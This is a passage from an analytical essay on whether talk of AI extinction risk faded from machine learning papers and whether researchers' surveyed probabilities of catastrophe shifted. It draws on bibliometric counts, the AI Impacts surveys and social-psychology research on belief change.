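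Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found growth from 2016 in the papers they reviewed. They also mapped which terms appeared together in titles and abstracts and found four clusters: human and social concerns such as trust, safe reinforcement learning, classification with noisy data, and deliberate attacks on models. None of the clusters is about catastrophe, but the map included only terms that appeared at least ten times, so it could easily have left out a few papers on extinction.

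The Map of Science, built by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), groups papers by their citations, so finding related papers depends less on wording. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used the map to survey robustness, interpretability and reward learning, which covers methods for teaching a system what people want. Citation groups could help identify reframed research, because an author who drops the word "superintelligence" may still cite the same papers. However, Toner and Acharya were surveying established technical areas and did not look for reframed research.

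*Who cares about trust?*, from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), used the same map to examine eighteen groups of papers on trustworthy AI. Most were in the fastest-growing quarter of all groups on the map, so research using this milder vocabulary was growing quickly, whether or not talk of extinction was.

ETO has also trained a model to pick out safety articles from hundreds of millions of scholarly works. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimates that researchers released about 30,000 such articles from 2017 to 2022, with growth of 315% over the period. An update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, estimates 45,000 from 2018 to 2023, with growth of 312%. Safety made up only about 2% of AI research in both periods. This is close to the invented example, except that the share held roughly steady instead of halving. The number of safety articles roughly quadrupled, but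 other AI research grew at a similar rate.

These figures can't show whether catastrophe became a more common subject. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported that the Georgetown team chose a definition of AI safety that went beyond existential risk. The team's clusters included gender bias and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the examples a model learns from.

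### The jump after 2023

More recent studies use a narrower definition, look only at leading conferences, and get very different results. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 onwards, based on their titles and abstracts. The model classed nine papers from 2019 as safety research (0.3% of that year's total), 101 from 2023, 370 from 2024 and 744 from 2025. In 2026 the share reached 8.3%, before NeurIPS had taken place.

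Silva and Oduro found almost the same curve in 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5%) to 160 in 2023 (1.5%) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), when they overtook papers on AI ethics. The agreement is reassuring, but the two studies are not fully independent. Both used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and sorted papers into nearly the same four categories, including a separate one for ordinary robustness work on narrow systems.

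With a looser definition, much of the drama disappears:

| Study | Conferences | Earlier share | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS | 1.0% (2022) | 6.1% |
| Silva and Oduro | Ten, including three on ethics | 1.5% (2023) | 6.4% |
| *Brainrot* | ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and ACL conferences | about 9% (2022) | about 12% |

*Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction as neglected risks, uses a safety category that is much larger at the start and grows by only a third. Many of the papers that a narrow count leaves out were presumably already being published under other headings.

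The timing suggests that the rise of language models caused the jump, and that courage had little to do with it. Khanbayov and Kurban found fewer than 340 papers a year with a keyword containing "language model" until 2022, and 3,720 in 2025. Researchers could test these models for deception, harmful answers and resistance to misuse, and companies wanted the results. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted papers on generative AI from leading companies and universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Safety and reliability accounted for 20% of the companies' papers and 14% of the universities'.

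Khanbayov and Kurban found only modest and uneven growth in papers on robustness, the respectable label of the 2010s, so the topic became less prominent as the conferences expanded. Safety's recent growth at these conferences therefore did not come simply from more of the old robustness research.

### Few papers on the most alarming topics

Silva and Oduro also sorted 2,182 safety papers by their main topic. Interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming, in which researchers try to provoke a model into misbehaving, made up 72%. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about:

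- scheming and deception (14);
- tests for dangerous abilities (11);
- control, meaning methods that keep a system in check even if it is working against its developers (2);
- biological risk (1).

They conclude that the catastrophic risks used to make the field's public case are "almost absent from its peer-reviewed output". More broadly, they wanted to find out whether safety research deals with harm to Black communities, and none of the 2,182 abstracts named any. They argue that safety researchers invoke catastrophe to set priorities but mostly measure models, and study neither catastrophe nor the people AI already harms.

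The figure of 28 is uncertain. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* puts 101 of 2,328 papers, or 4.3%, under the same four topics. It includes 2026 and a different set of conferences, but the gap probably also reflects differences in how each classifier defined the topics. In Silva and Oduro's count, each paper also has only one main topic, so a paper on finding hidden goals inside a network might be counted under interpretability even if its author is concerned only with rogue AI.

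Silva and Oduro also found that 37% of the safety abstracts mentioned no harm at all, a result that bears more directly on vocabulary. Reframing would produce abstracts like these, but technical abstracts usually look this way anyway, since an author with 200 words will often use them to describe the method. Their separate figure for harm to people, 11%, doesn't show how often authors raised catastrophic risk, because an abstract that mentioned only catastrophic risk would not have counted towards it.

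Roytburg and Miller's study has a similar limitation. They classified authors as safety or ethics researchers by the keywords in their papers, and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one community. Their ethics list includes "trustworthy AI". A researcher who worried about extinction but wrote about trustworthy AI would therefore have moved towards the ethics side of the graph, because the reframing hid that worry. The divide they found is real, but it partly reflects differences in vocabulary.

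### Papers and forums

Catastrophe terms could also become rarer in papers because people use them elsewhere. *Researching Alignment Research* (Kirchner et al., 2022) compared 707 papers on the preprint server arXiv with 2,138 posts on the Alignment Forum. Theoretical work was concentrated on the forum and applied work on arXiv. Someone who read only the papers would therefore have missed many of the arguments for why the experiments mattered.

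This fits the idea that researchers save their larger claims for a friendly audience. But the forum also had many writers who never submitted to conferences, and theoretical arguments are harder to publish whatever their topic. Separating these explanations would require comparing what the same person wrote on the forum and in conference papers.

The number of arXiv papers on alignment in Kirchner and colleagues' data appears to fall after 2019. The drop is a result of how they collected the papers, though a reader could mistake it for declining interest in alignment.

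### Did the words enter and then leave?

There is little sign that the vocabulary of catastrophic risk was common in machine learning papers before 2023. It appeared mostly in books, forums and a few long research agendas. *Concrete Problems* distanced itself from talk of superintelligence in 2016, and very few of the NeurIPS impact statements in 2020 seem to have mentioned catastrophic risk. A decline from such a low level would be hard to notice in conference papers.

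Hendrycks dropped stronger language in *Unsolved Problems*, and Ngo did the same for ICLR, but both brought it back in other work. A 2025 ICML paper has "existential risk" in its title.

Krueger complains instead that the word "safety" became diluted. The counts support him indirectly. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* checked which papers had a link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had one, but only 150 of the 954 from 2026 did, so most of the growth came from people outside the original community.

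This could make catastrophe terms seem to vanish while they were actually spreading. Suppose, purely for illustration, that half of the linked papers mention existential risk and 2% of the others do, in both years. Combining these invented rates with the real numbers of papers gives:

| | 2019 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that mention existential risk | about 3 | about 91 |
| Share of safety papers | 29% | 10% |
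| Share of all accepted papers | 0.1% | 0.8% |

Nobody in the example has changed their vocabulary or their mind. Even so, a veteran safety researcher would find the term in far fewer of the safety papers they read, and might conclude that colleagues were talking about the risk less. Someone from another subfield would see the term about eight times as often as before.

My best reading of the evidence would be the pattern in this table, though the true rates are unknown.

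### A count that would settle it

A search of research abstracts could readily supply the missing count for "extinction" and "existential risk". *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) tracks other groups of words this way, including in the abstracts of NeurIPS papers from 1987 to 2024. By 2024, authors at machine learning conferences were using words that advertise novelty at about 2.2 times the 2015 rate, and words about scale at about 3 times the 2015 rate.

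A convincing search would cover the main text and appendices of papers from about 2013 onwards, but not references or checklists. Someone would have to read the matches, or a random sample of them, to remove unrelated uses such as "catastrophic forgetting" and the extinction of bird species. The results should appear both as a share of all papers and as a share of safety papers, since the two could move in opposite directions.

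The most useful comparison would follow the same authors over time, to distinguish changes in their wording from changes in who was writing the papers. Comparing each conference paper with its earlier preprint would also show what authors removed before publication, but not whether a reviewer had asked them to.

The small number of papers limits what we can learn about the early years. If papers arrive independently, the nine safety papers in 2019 are compatible with an underlying average of about 4 to 17 a year, so a drop from nine papers to five could easily be due to chance.

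Deciding which papers are relevant to existential risk, whatever words they use, would be harder still. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* was meant to score this, but language models judged it poorly and people sometimes contradicted one another.

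## Did stated probabilities move as the vocabulary changed?

Word counts can't show how likely researchers think a catastrophe is, but researchers have estimated that probability in several surveys. The longest series comes from AI Impacts, the group that also recorded Etzioni's poll. Katja Grace, who has led every round, surveyed authors at leading conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Each time, the median respondent gave a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Other results changed a good deal, and most of the people surveyed in later rounds can't have been in the first, so the steady median doesn't establish that the field's beliefs stayed the same as its vocabulary changed.

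### The same question in three rounds

Grace and her colleagues asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", would exist at some point. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five possible overall impacts on humanity "in the long run". The best was "extremely good", with fast-growing human flourishing as the example, and the worst was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Extinction is only an example, so the figures for the worst outcome may include other disasters.

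*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the first round, which went to researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML in 2015. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) describes the second, which went to about half of the researchers who had published at those conferences in 2021. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the third, which added three more conferences and a journal.

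| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People contacted | 1,634 | about 4,271 | 18,459 |
| Replies | 352 (21%) | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean | 9% | 14% | 9% |
| Share who said 10% or more | not reported | 48% | 38% |

Few researchers gave an answer near the median, though people often quote it as the typical researcher's view. In 2022, 25% of respondents said 0% and 48% said at least 10%, leaving only about a quarter in between. If another 3% of respondents had moved up to 10%, the median would have doubled from 5% to 10%.

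The mean is more sensitive than the median to people with extreme views. In *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, Grace (2023) lined up every respondent's answer from the first two rounds and was most struck by a "new big black bar of doom" at the pessimistic end. By 2023 the mean had fallen back to its old level, although one respondent in ten still gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 25%.

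The fall came in the October 2023 round, a few months after the Statement on AI Risk had made it much easier to talk about extinction. If fear of ridicule had been holding down researchers' confidential answers, those answers should have risen. Instead, they fell on this question and hardly changed on a more direct question about extinction. So stigma probably had little effect on what researchers wrote in a confidential survey, though it may have affected their papers. The comparison isn't clean, because researchers had also spent months using chatbots that mostly did as they were told, which may have reassured some of them. The wider range of conferences surveyed seems to matter less, because the NeurIPS and ICML authors in the 2023 sample answered much like everyone else.

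A separate 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), used the same five outcomes and found a lower median probability for the worst one, 2%. But most of its respondents had read a less demanding definition of advanced AI, under which machines outperform the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. AI Impacts warns against comparing the two surveys directly for this reason, and the sequence of 5%, 2% and 5% is not good evidence that estimates fell and then recovered.

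Grace wrote in AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on its survey methods that she had run a fourth round in 2024 and that the results were "coming soon".

### Attitudes moved more than the median

Russell's argument about badly specified goals, which most respondents in 2016 had accepted but few had found pressing, was in the later surveys too. Researchers' opinion of it had risen considerably by 2022:

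| | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| The argument points at a problem of at least moderate importance | 70% | 82% |
| Work on it today is less valuable than work on other AI problems | 63% | 40% |
| Work on it today is more valuable than work on other AI problems | 8% | 27% |
| Society should give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 69% |

In 2023 the last figure was 70%. Over the same years, the median probability of the worst outcome did not change. Someone who saw only the table above would probably have guessed that researchers had become much more afraid of extinction.

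One explanation is that language models had made alignment a practical problem, which researchers could value without fearing extinction. The broader meaning of "AI safety" is a less likely explanation, because the surveys supplied their own definition, which covered interpretability, policy and "long-term existential risks from AI systems" and stayed the same from 2016 to 2022. In 2023, Grace and colleagues tested a broader version by showing some respondents an additional example of safety research, on finding and reducing bias in AI models. It made no detectable difference to how much priority people thought the field deserved.

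Respondents' forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved by only one year in the six years to 2022, from 2061 to 2060. Between 2022 and 2023 it moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, so respondents evidently revised their answers when something happened that they considered relevant. An earlier date needn't change the 5% answer to the impact question, though, because that question told people to assume that the machines would exist.

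In all three rounds, the median respondent gave a 10% chance of sudden superintelligence, meaning that machines would be vastly better than humans at every profession within two years of matching them. Writers on existential risk had meanwhile put much more effort into scenarios of gradual change. Most conference authors apparently either didn't notice this shift or had no need to make it, since they had always thought a sudden leap unlikely.

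The most recent change is in what researchers want done. In 2023, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys asked different questions, and neither preference can be read as a probability, because a person can want a pause over a 5% risk or over unemployment.

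### Small changes of wording

In 2022 AI Impacts also asked some respondents more directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 2023 survey had three versions of this question, and each person saw only one of them:

| Cause or time limit in the question | Replies | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
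| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The answers in the last row are inconsistent with those in the first. If people lose control of an advanced AI and die out, AI advances have caused their extinction, so the third probability should be no higher than the first. AI Impacts noticed the same pattern in 2022 and offered two explanations. It could have been chance, since only about 150 people had answered each version, or respondents could have found the more detailed story more convincing, a well-known error in judging probabilities.

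With the larger numbers from 2023, chance looks like a poor explanation. Using the standard deviations of 23 and 26 points that Grace and colleagues report, the gap between the means in standard errors is

(19.4 − 16.2) / √(23²/1,321 + 26²/661) ≈ 2.7

A gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. Just mentioning a way things could go wrong seems to have raised people's estimates.

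Wording affects the headline figures too. Between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the version of the question, gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance, compared with 38% for the "extremely bad" outcome in the main question. A writer can therefore use the same survey to report that more than a third of researchers see a serious danger, or that about half do.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) points to a much larger effect in a 2023 experiment, which asked college graduates, not AI researchers, to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when respondents answered with a percentage. It was 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. The first answer is 750,000 times the second. Grace and colleagues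 suggest that expertise and quantitative training might weaken the effect, but even an effect a thousand times weaker would turn 5% into roughly 1 in 15,000.

The 5% figure is imprecise, and it would be unwise to base a policy on the difference between 5% and 2%. The trend is more reliable than the level, because any bias from a question's wording should be about the same each time the question is repeated. The main strength of the AI Impacts series is therefore that it kept most of its questions unchanged for seven years.

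### Giving 5% and worrying about something else

A team at University College London asked AI researchers in more than 90 countries for open-ended answers rather than probabilities. The question was "What worries you most about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand, as Karanam describes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came up in 3.4% of answers, less often than hype about AI (5.1%).

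Another 4% mentioned alignment or control, and smaller groups mentioned disempowerment, very advanced AI, or safety in general. All of these together make up at most 12%, and some of those people will have had milder problems in mind. Karanam's article, published by Responsible AI UK, presents the result as a corrective to headlines about extinction. It is a good corrective when read as a description of what researchers bring up unprompted.

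Karanam's results don't contradict the AI Impacts surveys. The percentages in the full table add up to about 137%, so respondents named only one or two concerns on average. A person who thinks extinction has a 5% chance and misinformation is already here would naturally write "misinformation", even while agreeing that extinction is possible and much worse.

The AI Impacts respondents show the same combination. In 2023, Grace and colleagues listed eleven scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next 30 years. False information such as deepfakes came first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion (79%). The same sample's median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%. About 55% said that concerns about future risks from AI were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research.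 Evidently a researcher can attribute most fear of catastrophe to ignorance and still not put the chance near zero.

Each side can reasonably criticise the question the other prefers. The AI Impacts question introduces extinction to respondents who may never have considered it, and a polite or cautious person will hesitate to write 0%. The open question captures whatever comes to mind first, which depends on the news and on what colleagues talk about. If extinction is an awkward subject, people will mention it less even when they think it fairly likely.

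The two answers are still in tension. If everyone alive would die in an extinction, a 5% chance of one means an expected 400 million deaths, far more than anyone expects from deepfakes. A researcher who believed the number and reasoned this way would be unlikely to put misinformation first. Most people don't rank their worries by multiplying probabilities and deaths, and many discount anything that seems decades away. It is also likely that many respondents use "5%" to mean something like "I can't rule it out". In that case, the open answers are a better guide to what researchers think about from day to day, and so to what they put in papers, while the numbers are a better guide to what they will concede when pressed.

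### Different groups, different numbers

Who is asked matters at least as much as how the question is worded. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. Both questions asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been. The median answer was 20% when the cause was too little technical safety research, and 30% when the cause was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. These medians are higher than the 5% from conference authors partly because the questions cover more than extinction, but surely mostly because Bensinger asked people who had chosen to make AI risk their job.

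Self-selection can produce even higher numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event on existential risk before it began, using a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. The median answer was in the 40–60% band. A researcher who attended a few such events could easily misjudge what the field believes, as could one whose colleagues all find the subject silly.

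The AI Impacts surveys replaced an earlier one, reported in Müller and Bostrom (2016). *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* questioned four groups in 2012 and 2013, including the hundred most-cited researchers, whose answers Dafoe and Russell cited against Etzioni. On average, respondents saw about a one in three chance that advanced AI would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad". In the AI Impacts surveys, the mean combined probability of the two worst outcomes was 23% in 2016 and 31% in 2022. These three figures are not good evidence of a trend, because some of the earlier groups were people at conferences on general AI and its philosophy, who are not much like NeurIPS authors.

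The least worried respondents to the survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* were also the least familiar with safety concepts. Severin Field, who ran the survey, emailed 1,090 people, and about a tenth replied. According to the paper's detailed results, 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it (the paper's summary implies even less familiarity). Among academics, the figure was 70%. A third of respondents said the same of the alignment problem, while almost all were familiar with logistic regression, a standard statistical method.

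The connection between familiarity and concern may partly reflect who took part. Around ten of Field's respondents were safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship programme he belonged to. They strongly disagreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, while academics and engineers slightly agreed on average. A group that is both knowledgeable and worried will create a link between knowledge and worry in the whole sample, even if there is none among the other respondents. The AI Impacts data provide a better check. In 2023, respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 9% probability of extinction, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about them. The difference is modest and could have arisen because worried people think about the subject more.

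Field measured agreement with statements and did not ask for probabilities. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures total 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. They may have meant that the danger is real but smaller than people say. They would look worried or sceptical depending on which of the two answers a reader saw.

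### What anonymity removes

The AI Impacts surveys promised confidentiality, which removes the most obvious reasons to lie, such as fear of hiring committees or ridicule from colleagues. The acknowledgements of the 2023 paper suggest that many respondents weren't very nervous anyway. Hundreds of them, including Bengio and Hendrycks, agreed to be named as participants, though not to have their answers published. Some people now publicly give higher probabilities than the median confidential answer. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported one such estimate from a senior researcher.

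Anonymity doesn't remove every pressure on respondents. They might want to please the people who wrote the survey or influence the headlines. Those who doubt the promise of confidentiality may also answer cautiously, since the invitation comes to their own email address and contains a private link. Anonymity also can't undo the effect of years spent among people who treat a claim as absurd, if those years have changed what a researcher finds believable.

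In 2023, respondents in universities and in industry both gave extinction a median probability of 5%. If the wish to look respectable in academia had been lowering people's answers, the academics should have given lower numbers, unless companies discouraged talk of extinction just as much. Like the lack of any rise in 2023, this suggests that academic pressure was not lowering the answers, but the evidence is weak because people move between universities and companies and publish at the same conferences.

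Social scientists can study sensitive subjects more directly with a list experiment. They give half the respondents four harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half get the same four plus a fifth, such as "AI is more likely than not to cause human extinction". Respondents never say which statements they accept. If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.4, about 30% accept the fifth statement. The gap between that share and the share who agree when asked openly would measure preference falsification. None of the surveys described here used this method. It needs large samples, but the 2023 round had enough respondents to try it.

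### The people who did not reply

In 2023, 85% of the researchers who received an invitation did not take part. If 38% of the 15% who replied saw at least a 10% chance of the worst outcome, they make up about 6% of everyone contacted. On the most extreme assumptions, the true share could be anywhere from about 6%, if none of the others agreed, to about 91%, if all of them did.

More plausible assumptions give a useful range. Suppose that worried researchers were one and a half times as likely to reply as unworried ones. If *p* is the true share of worried researchers, then

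1.5p / (1.5p + 1 − p) = 0.38

which gives *p* ≈ 29%. If the unworried were one and a half times as likely to reply, the true share would be about 48%. Either way, a sizeable minority of the field would remain worried.

Selection could have biased the survey results in either direction. People who care about AI risk may be glad to be asked, while critics may refuse on principle, as Dietterich did. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, told Scientific American that some people in AI are uncomfortable with the focus on existential risk and with the influence of effective altruists, whose movement has made AI risk one of its main causes. Open Philanthropy, which has close ties to that movement, paid for the 2023 survey. Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against worrying. On the other hand, very worried researchers could have left for companies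 or nonprofits where they publish less, or they may be too busy to respond.

Grace and colleagues tried to limit nonresponse bias by telling people only that the survey was about the future of AI progress, and by offering $50 for about 16 minutes of work after a trial showed that payment raised the response rate. They also used public information to compare 369 people who had replied with 589 who hadn't. Researchers in industry were only 61% as likely to reply as the average, women 66%, and people with at least 1,000 citations 69%. Most of these traits had little connection with people's answers. Only about 10% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which suggests that enthusiasts did not dominate the survey.

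The shortage of highly cited respondents is a bigger problem. In 2016, too, those who replied had shorter careers and fewer citations than those who didn't. If senior academics dismiss the subject faster, as Hobbhahn found in his conversations, the surveys make the field look somewhat more worried than it is. Comparing careers and citations also can't detect differences in opinion between researchers with similar records.

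People who opened the survey could not continue past the central question, on the long-run impact of AI, without answering it. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it.

### New people in the sample

A median can also move when nobody has changed their mind. In the earlier example, 60 researchers say 10% and 40 say 1%. If 100 newcomers arrive who all say 1%, the median drops from 10% to 1%, and the share who say at least 10% falls from 60% to 30%. Just 21 such newcomers would lower the median to 1%, because 61 people would then say 1% and 60 would say 10%.

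The composition effect can also hide a change of mind or make it appear to go the other way. Suppose all 40 original sceptics are persuaded and start saying 10%, while the same 100 newcomers arrive. Half the field now says 10% and half says 1%, so the median is 5.5%. A survey would show a sharp fall in concern even though everyone who changed their mind had become more worried.

The pool of researchers for the AI Impacts surveys changed at least this quickly. In 2016 there were 1,634 authors to contact. The 4,271 people contacted in 2022 were about half of the authors from the same two conferences, so the full pool had grown to roughly 8,500. Even if every author from the first round had still been publishing there, they would have made up less than a fifth of the second pool. The true share must be much lower, since many students leave research. The two medians of 5% therefore come mostly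 from different people, and one group's views could have changed a lot without much effect on the overall result.

Surveys that question different people each time can miss changes in individuals' estimates, so detecting those changes requires asking the same people again. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2019 by writing to all 352 respondents from 2016. They got 84 replies, of which they could match 49 to earlier answers. For these 49, the date by which high-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2062 to 2076. The equivalent date was 2058 for all the 2016 respondents and 2060 for a new sample in 2019. The estimate therefore moved 14 years among people who answered twice but only two years between the separate samples, though with so few repeat respondents the larger shift could easily be noise.

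That comparison was about dates. For the question about extinction, Zhang and colleagues combined the returning respondents with the new ones, so the 2% median doesn't show whether anyone's estimate had changed since 2016. AI Impacts also planned a matched panel in 2022 and gave returning participants the questions they had answered before, but its summary of the results doesn't compare their old and new answers.

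Across the field as a whole, the typical stated probability neither fell sharply while researchers were writing about robustness and reliability nor rose sharply once they could sign statements about extinction. The series can't show whether the researchers who dropped the word "extinction" from their papers also lowered their estimates, because nobody has matched the survey answers to the papers. The surveyors could do this without publishing any names, by comparing what returning respondents wrote in each period with the numbers they gave.

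*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) is better designed for tracking whether stated probabilities moved. Every month, the Forecasting Research Institute asks the same panel of computer scientists, economists and other experts for probabilities, so it can follow individuals as the news and the vocabulary change. The panel began after most of the reframing had taken place.

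## Can adopting milder language change what a researcher believes?

Psychologists have found that people can come to believe what they say, but the effect is smaller and depends more on circumstances than the classic experiments suggested. Nobody seems to have tested it on researchers who write about AI risk. The best-known researchers who toned down their papers stayed worried, but anyone whose worry faded would have had little reason to announce it.

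### Arguing for something you don't believe

In 1959 the psychologists Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had students spend an hour on dull tasks, such as turning pegs on a board. They then paid some students $1 and others $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. The students who got $1 later rated the tasks at 1.35 on average, on a scale from −5 to 5, and those who got $20 rated them at −0.05. The leading theories of the time had predicted that a larger reward would change attitudes more, according to FORRT's textbook chapter *Cognitive Dissonance*.

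Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding contradictory thoughts. Students who had lied for $20 could tell themselves they did it for the money. Those who had lied for $1 had no such excuse, so they reduced the discomfort by deciding that the tasks had been fairly interesting.

Later experimenters mostly varied how free people felt to refuse, instead of how much they earned. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran the largest test so far, with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. One group wrote arguments for an unpopular university policy, usually higher tuition fees, after a reminder that they could decline. A second group wrote the same essay without the reminder, and a third wrote about other policies. Most of the students had also given their opinion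 at least a week earlier, so the researchers could measure how much each person changed:

| Group | Average rise in support, on a nine-point scale |
|---|---|
| Argued for the policy, with a reminder that they could refuse | 1.00 |
| Argued for the policy, on plain instructions | 0.97 |
| Wrote about other policies | 0.47 |

Whether students were free to refuse to write the essay made no detectable difference to their views, although dissonance researchers had long considered that freedom essential. Writing the essay had a small effect, but the students who had freely argued for higher fees still strongly opposed them afterwards, with an average score of 2.6 out of 9.

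Critics objected that even the second group felt moderately free, so both groups may have experienced dissonance. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, answer that nine earlier studies reported support for the theory although participants in the equivalent group felt even freer. They don't claim to have disproved the theory, because they tested only one of its standard experiments. But most of the earlier studies they list had only about 10 to 25 people in each group, and in none of them did the researchers publicly commit to an analysis in advance.

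Unlike these students, a researcher who writes "robustness" for ten years isn't arguing against her own view. Everything she writes about misleading inputs may be true, and she can believe all of it while leaving out her main reason for caring. She also gets publications and perhaps a job in return, so she is more like the student paid $20 than the one paid $1. On Festinger's reasoning, she should feel little pressure to change her mind.

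Vaidis and colleagues mention a simpler explanation for their result, that the students persuaded themselves by thinking up arguments. This could happen to our researcher too. After writing twenty introductions on why robustness matters to hospitals and carmakers, she may come to care more about hospitals and cars, but she could still think extinction just as likely as before.

The laboratory effect also can't simply be multiplied by the number of papers a researcher writes. At about half a point per paper, sixteen papers would move her from one end of the nine-point scale to the other, which is absurd, so any real effect must level off. The students gave their final opinions in the same session as the essay, so the experiment doesn't show whether the change lasted until the next day.

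### Describing something to suit a listener

A second line of research began with an experiment by Higgins and Rholes in 1978. *Shared Reality* (Higgins, Rossignac-Milon and Echterhoff, 2021) describes the usual version. Participants read about a man called Michael, who rarely changes his mind once he has made a decision, even when he probably should. They then describe him to someone who supposedly likes or dislikes him. People tend to call Michael "persistent" if the listener likes him and "stubborn" if the listener doesn't. When they later try to recall the original text, they remember it as closer to the description they gave.

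The same thing could easily happen in a university. Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll (2005) give the example of a professor who believes that a colleague likes a new graduate student, and who therefore gives a relatively favourable account of the student's behaviour in class.

Later experiments showed that the speaker's motive matters. In one from 2008, some participants earned money for fitting their description to the listener, and others exaggerated it for fun. Both groups tailored their messages more than ordinary participants did, but their memories did not shift. German students who described someone to a Turkish student also tailored the message without coming to believe it. Higgins and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on wanting a connection with the listener and trusting the listener as a guide to the truth. Echterhoff, Kopietz and Higgins report in *Shared Reality in Intergroup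 Communication* that the effect did appear with Turkish listeners in some conditions, including when the audience was three Turks who all held the same opinion of the person.

If these findings apply to research papers, deliberate reframing is fairly unlikely to change a researcher's beliefs. A researcher who writes "robustness" because she thinks reviewers are prejudiced against talk of extinction resembles the participants who did it for money. A new student who admires her colleagues and wants to understand the subject as they do is more likely to change her beliefs, especially since her colleagues are experts and seem to agree. Over ten years, the first researcher could also become more like the student, as the strangers on review committees become her friends.

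The laboratory task is a poor match in other ways. Participants have no prior opinion of Michael, while someone worried about extinction may have held that view for years and can reread the arguments. But many results in AI safety are as ambiguous as Michael's character. A researcher who has described the CoinRun agent fifty times as a failure to generalise may come to remember the result as less alarming than she first found it. The effect itself also needs more independent testing, because much of the evidence Higgins and colleagues cite is their own work.

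### When the arguments stop circulating

The economist Timur Kuran gave the standard account of preference falsification in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). He argues that people choose what to say by weighing the satisfaction of speaking honestly against the reaction they expect. Their private beliefs survive at first, but people learn much of what they know from public discussion. Once everyone is afraid to voice an opinion, the next generation never hears the arguments for it and may not think of it themselves. Kuran's evidence is mostly historical, from cases such as communist Eastern Europe and the Indian caste system.

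Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s illustrate the first stage. Participants had to say which of several lines matched another in length, after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. They went along with the actors about a third of the time, but much less often when they could write their answers privately, which shows that many who went along didn't believe the answer they gave.

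On this account, a researcher who writes "robustness" for ten years stays worried, but her students don't become worried because they know the argument only from her papers. The field's average estimate of the risk would fall even though no individual's did. Many of the researchers Gates interviewed in 2022 were hearing the main arguments for the first time, as we would expect on Kuran's account. But that might equally be because the arguments had never been common in machine learning. The arguments also never really stopped circulating. A curious student in 2018 could find them within an afternoon in a bestselling book or on a public forum, while dissident writing in East Germany could not be found so easily.

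Kuran also showed how public opinion can change suddenly when private opinion has not. Suppose that all ten researchers in a department are worried about extinction. One will say so whatever the others do. The other nine will speak only after a certain number of colleagues have, and those numbers are

2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9.

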